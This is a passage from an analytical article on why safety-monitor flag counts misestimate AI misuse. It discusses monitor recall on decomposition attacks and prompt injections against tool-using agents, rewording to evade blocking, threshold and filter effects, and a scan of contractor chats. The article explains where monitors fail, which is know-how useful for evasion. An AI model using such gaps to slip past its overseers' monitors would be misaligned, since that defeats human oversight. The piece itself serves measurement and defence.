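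The adjusted count, which still uses the old recall and false positive rate, falls further, to 0.05%. The company could conclude that blocking had cut misuse by 40% or 50%, although misuse had not fallen. If harmless users whom the company blocked by mistake also reworded their requests, false alarms would fall, and both estimates would drop again.

A test by Pramod and colleagues shows how much a monitor's recall can depend on the kind of attack. They ran monitors on about 6,200 synthetic transcripts of AI agents, systems that use tools such as email to carry out tasks. Besides decomposition attacks, the transcripts include prompt injections, in which an outsider hides an instruction in something the agent reads. The table shows the recall of four monitors, all running on Gemma 4, at thresholds that wrongly flag at most 10% of harmless transcripts.

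| What the monitor reads and judges | Decomposition attacks | Prompt injections |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message | 78% | 82% |
| The whole conversation, for the intent behind the tasks | 96% | No threshold met the limit |
| The whole conversation, for the agent's latest action | 94% | 99.7% |
| User messages and tool output, for a harmful goal, with step-by-step reasoning | 95% | 22% |

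On prompt injections, the monitor that judged intent flagged at least 63% of harmless transcripts at every threshold. A change in the mix of attacks could also distort a trend. If the traffic of the monitor in the last row went from all decomposition attacks to an even mix of the two kinds, its recall would fall from 95% to about 58%, assuming these rates held in the mixed traffic. It would correctly flag over a third fewer transcripts, even though the amount of misuse hadn't changed. This shift would affect the monitor that judged the agent's actions much less.

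A single model wrote all the agents' replies and tool outputs in this benchmark, and Pramod and colleagues say that good results on it are not evidence of robustness against a deliberate adversary. Recall could therefore change more in real traffic than it does between these two kinds of attack.

Recall also varied greatly between data sets in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026). A classifier trained specifically for one collection of harmful outputs caught nearly all the unsafe outputs in its test set. Llama Guard, a general-purpose safety classifier, caught less than 80% of the unsafe conversations in a set where people had deliberately tried to get harmful answers from a model. Both the classifiers and the data differed, so the comparison doesn't show what caused the gap, but it is a reason not to assume that recall on a developer's own test set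 will hold for attacks that other people devise.

### When the model changes

A monitor's count can also become wrong when the developer updates the model being monitored. Pramod and colleagues took harmful conversations and made copies in which the agent refuses at the point where it began to do harm in the original. They define harm by what the agent does, so these copies count as harmless. Monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged between 28% and 48% of the copies on most of the models tested.

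Suppose a company counts conversations in which its agent did something harmful, and its monitor flags 94% of them. An update then makes the agent refuse in half of 1,000 such conversations, so the number of harmful conversations falls by 50%. The monitor's flags on the same 1,000 conversations fall by only 24% to 35%, from 940 to between 610 and 710, because it still flags many of the refusals.

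If the company counted harmful requests instead, the correct count would not change, since users asked for the same things as before. The company has to choose between these definitions before it labels any data, because a classifier matched to the number of harmful actions can't be relied on to count harmful requests.

### Blocking thresholds and reporting thresholds

Developers have good reasons to choose thresholds that give bad counts. Schirmer and colleagues study monitors that raise an alarm while a model is still producing its answer, when a false alarm interrupts a legitimate user. One of their methods picks the most sensitive threshold that satisfies

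n / (n + 1) × observed false alarm rate + 1 / (n + 1) ≤ ε

n is the number of labelled safe conversations, and ε is the highest false alarm rate the developer will accept. The second term accounts for the limited sample size. Even if the monitor raises no false alarms on the labelled data, n must be at least 1/ε − 1, so a limit of 0.02% requires at least 4,999 labelled safe conversations. The guarantee holds on average over possible labelled samples, and only if the labelled conversations come from the same distribution as the live traffic.

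This rule limits false alarms regardless of how many misses result, so the two would cancel out only by chance. The limits in such studies are also far too loose for counting rare misuse. The lowest limit in one of Schirmer and colleagues' comparisons was 5%, and Pramod and colleagues allowed 10%. With a false positive rate of 10% and recall between 78% and 96%, a monitor's raw count would be right only at a prevalence between about 32% and 69%, depending on recall.

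Pramod and colleagues did not intend their monitors to be used for counting. They point out that misuse is rare in the world but not in their benchmark, so they avoid F1, which depends on prevalence. Their results are useful for comparing monitors, but don't show recall at a false positive rate of 0.02%.

A threshold chosen for blocking may also have to change. Suppose the company starts with the wide threshold and reports a misuse rate of 0.19%. After complaints about wrongly blocked requests, it switches to the strict one, and over the same period actual misuse doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%. Its reported rate would fall by about a quarter, to 0.145%.

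Adding a filter behind the classifier has the same effect. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary by thezvi (2026), describes how Anthropic monitors its own models for misbehavior in internal work. A second stage of checks cut false positives by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also removed most of the true positives. Suppose a misuse monitor with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% got a similar filter, which removed half of its correct flags. In the invented traffic, its flags would fall from about 10,900, eleven times the true number, to about 500, half the true number.

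Changes in coverage can distort the count as well. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the internal monitors check between 0.02% and 100% of traffic, depending on its type. If the flags were not weighted for these differences, their total would change whenever the company changed its sampling.

Part of this problem is easy to fix. If the company stores the classifier's scores, it can use separate thresholds for blocking and reporting, and keep the reporting threshold fixed when its blocking policy changes. When it replaces the classifier or rewrites the policy, it can score one month of traffic with both versions and publish both results. Readers would then see how much of the change in the reported misuse rate came from the new way of measuring it.

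A fixed reporting threshold doesn't remove every effect of blocking, because blocking changes the traffic. One person may give up after a single blocked request, while another tries 20 wordings. The number of unsafe requests can therefore rise or fall with the blocking policy even if the same number of people want the same things. Counting users instead of requests would reduce this problem, but the false positive rate is larger per user.

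### A scan with 1,197 flags

In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) disclosed a search through old conversations that shows how much flags and confirmed misuse can differ. The search covered about 133 million exchanges with about 50,000 contractors who gave feedback on Anthropic's models. The classifiers that normally block harmful biological content were not running during these conversations. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message that people had sent, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk.

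| Origin of the flagged transcripts | Number |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, using the same systems | 757 |
| Red-teaming exercises, in which people deliberately try to get harmful answers | 378 |
| Everything else | 62 |

Staff read all 62 transcripts in the last group and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though The Next Web mentions a handful of conversations that could have both harmless and harmful uses. rud.is also reports no evidence of concerning misuse in the 62.

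A raw count would have suggested 1,197 cases of misuse. The classifier was probably right about the content of most of the flagged transcripts. A red-teamer who asks how to make a pathogen more dangerous sends the kind of content the classifier is meant to detect, but for a different purpose. Correcting the count with error rates measured on harmful content therefore wouldn't remove these transcripts. To exclude them, the company has to know who sent them and why, which may not be in the text.

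The scan also shows why "confirmed" cases may not be all the cases. A check of 30 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts found no misuse, but that result is statistically compatible with about 40 cases among the 378. Staff also can't find what the classifier missed by reading only flagged transcripts. Even if they had labelled 10,000 random exchanges and found nothing harmful, the upper end of a 95% interval would be about 49,000 harmful exchanges among 133 million. When misuse is this rare, reviewers probably use their time better by reading the most suspicious cases carefully than by trying to estimate a rate.

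The published numbers don't give a flag rate either, because the 133 million are exchanges and the 1,197 are transcripts, which can each contain many exchanges. Applying the result to ordinary users would also be a mistake, because few of them are paid to test a model's defences.

### Who decides the true label?

Red-teamers are a clear case once a company knows who they are, but many other cases stay doubtful even after an expert has read them. OpenAI found that clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time when rating ChatGPT's responses in mental health conversations as desirable or undesirable. The clinicians were judging responses, many of them chosen to be difficult, so these figures don't measure how often they would agree about whether a typical user is in distress. But a classifier trained on such labels would learn the raters' standards.

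In Pramod and colleagues' benchmark, AI models identified the message in each decomposition attack where the agent first did something harmful. When two models labelled the same 40 transcripts, they picked exactly the same message in 67.5% of them. A company that counts harmful messages would get different totals from two such labellers.

Training a classifier to count makes the choice of labeller especially important. Suppose one team labels 1,000 requests in a set as unsafe and another team, reading the same policy more broadly, labels 1,400. A classifier that matches the first team's total is 29% too low by the second team's standard. More training can't settle which team is right. The company can only write a clearer policy, have both teams label some of the same requests, and publish how much the rate changes with the interpretation.

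### A test on AI traffic

Pramod and colleagues measured how well monitors catch misuse, and Schirmer and colleagues measured how well they limit false alarms. Neither group compared the number of flags with the number of harmful conversations in realistic traffic. Almost all experiments on counting have used other kinds of data. AI developers could test a counting loss by training two monitors on the same AI traffic, one with that loss and one with an ordinary loss, and comparing their counts in later months.

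The experimenters could train both monitors on the first six months of a year and test them on the last six. They would apply one written policy to the whole year and count conversations throughout. Both monitors would start from the same model and be trained on the same labelled conversations with the same amount of computing. The experimenters would choose each monitor's settings to minimise its counting error at low prevalence, so that poor settings didn't put either at a disadvantage.

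For each month, they would compare these estimates:

1. The ordinary monitor's raw count at its usual threshold.
2. Its raw count at a count-matched threshold.
3. The raw count from the monitor trained with a counting loss.
4. Corrected counts from both monitors, with error rates measured in the training months.
5. The same corrected counts, with error rates updated from a small labelled sample of the new month.

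The count-matched threshold is the most important control. Without it, the counting loss could appear better only because it moved the threshold. The updated error rates would show whether a few new labels help more than a new training objective. For a fair comparison, the experimenters should also use those labels to reset the thresholds for the raw counts.

The later months need a trustworthy reference rate. With 10,000 labels a month and a sample guided by a classifier as good as the invented example at the wide threshold, the reference rate would have a standard error of about 11%, which is too large to distinguish a method that is off by 5% from one that is off by 10%. With 100,000 labels, the standard error would drop to about 3.5%. People would have to check the labels that carry the most weight, because a language model's labelling mistakes could make a monitor with similar mistakes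 look more accurate than it is.

The experimenters should also vary prevalence artificially, from 0.01% to 1%. Suppose a month has 1,000 unsafe conversations and 999,000 safe ones, a prevalence of 0.1%. They could lower it to about 0.01% by keeping only 100 of the unsafe conversations, or raise it to 1% by keeping all 1,000 and only 99,000 of the safe ones. Mislabelled conversations matter a great deal at the low end. If another 100 unsafe conversations were mislabelled as safe, the true prevalence would be 0.02%, twice what the experimenters thought.

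Chance also matters more when misuse is rare. With 100 unsafe conversations in a million, a monitor with the middle threshold's error rates would flag about 280, give or take 15. That variation is 15% of the true count of 100, so the experimenters would need many batches to detect a small difference between methods. Reusing the same 100 unsafe conversations in every batch wouldn't provide the same information as finding new ones.

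Existing benchmarks are too small for this. Pramod and colleagues' decomposition set has 583 harmless transcripts, so adding a single harmful one gives a prevalence of 0.17%. Developers have enough traffic. ThePrint reports that an Anthropic study of sycophancy used one million randomly sampled Claude.ai conversations. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a sample of that size would contain about 1,000 unsafe conversations.

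Artificial batches favour correction, so the comparison also needs the unaltered later months, which would show what happens when users and models change. To test deliberate adaptation, a separate group of testers could learn which requests one copy of the system blocks and reword them. The experimenters would then count the original and reworded requests with the same monitors.

The results should include each month's relative error and whether the estimate was too high or too low. The experimenters should also check how often each method gets the direction of a real monthly change right. The new loss would be justified only if its raw count were more accurate than the count-matched one in the later months, and at least as close to the reference rate as a corrected count that used the same number of labels.
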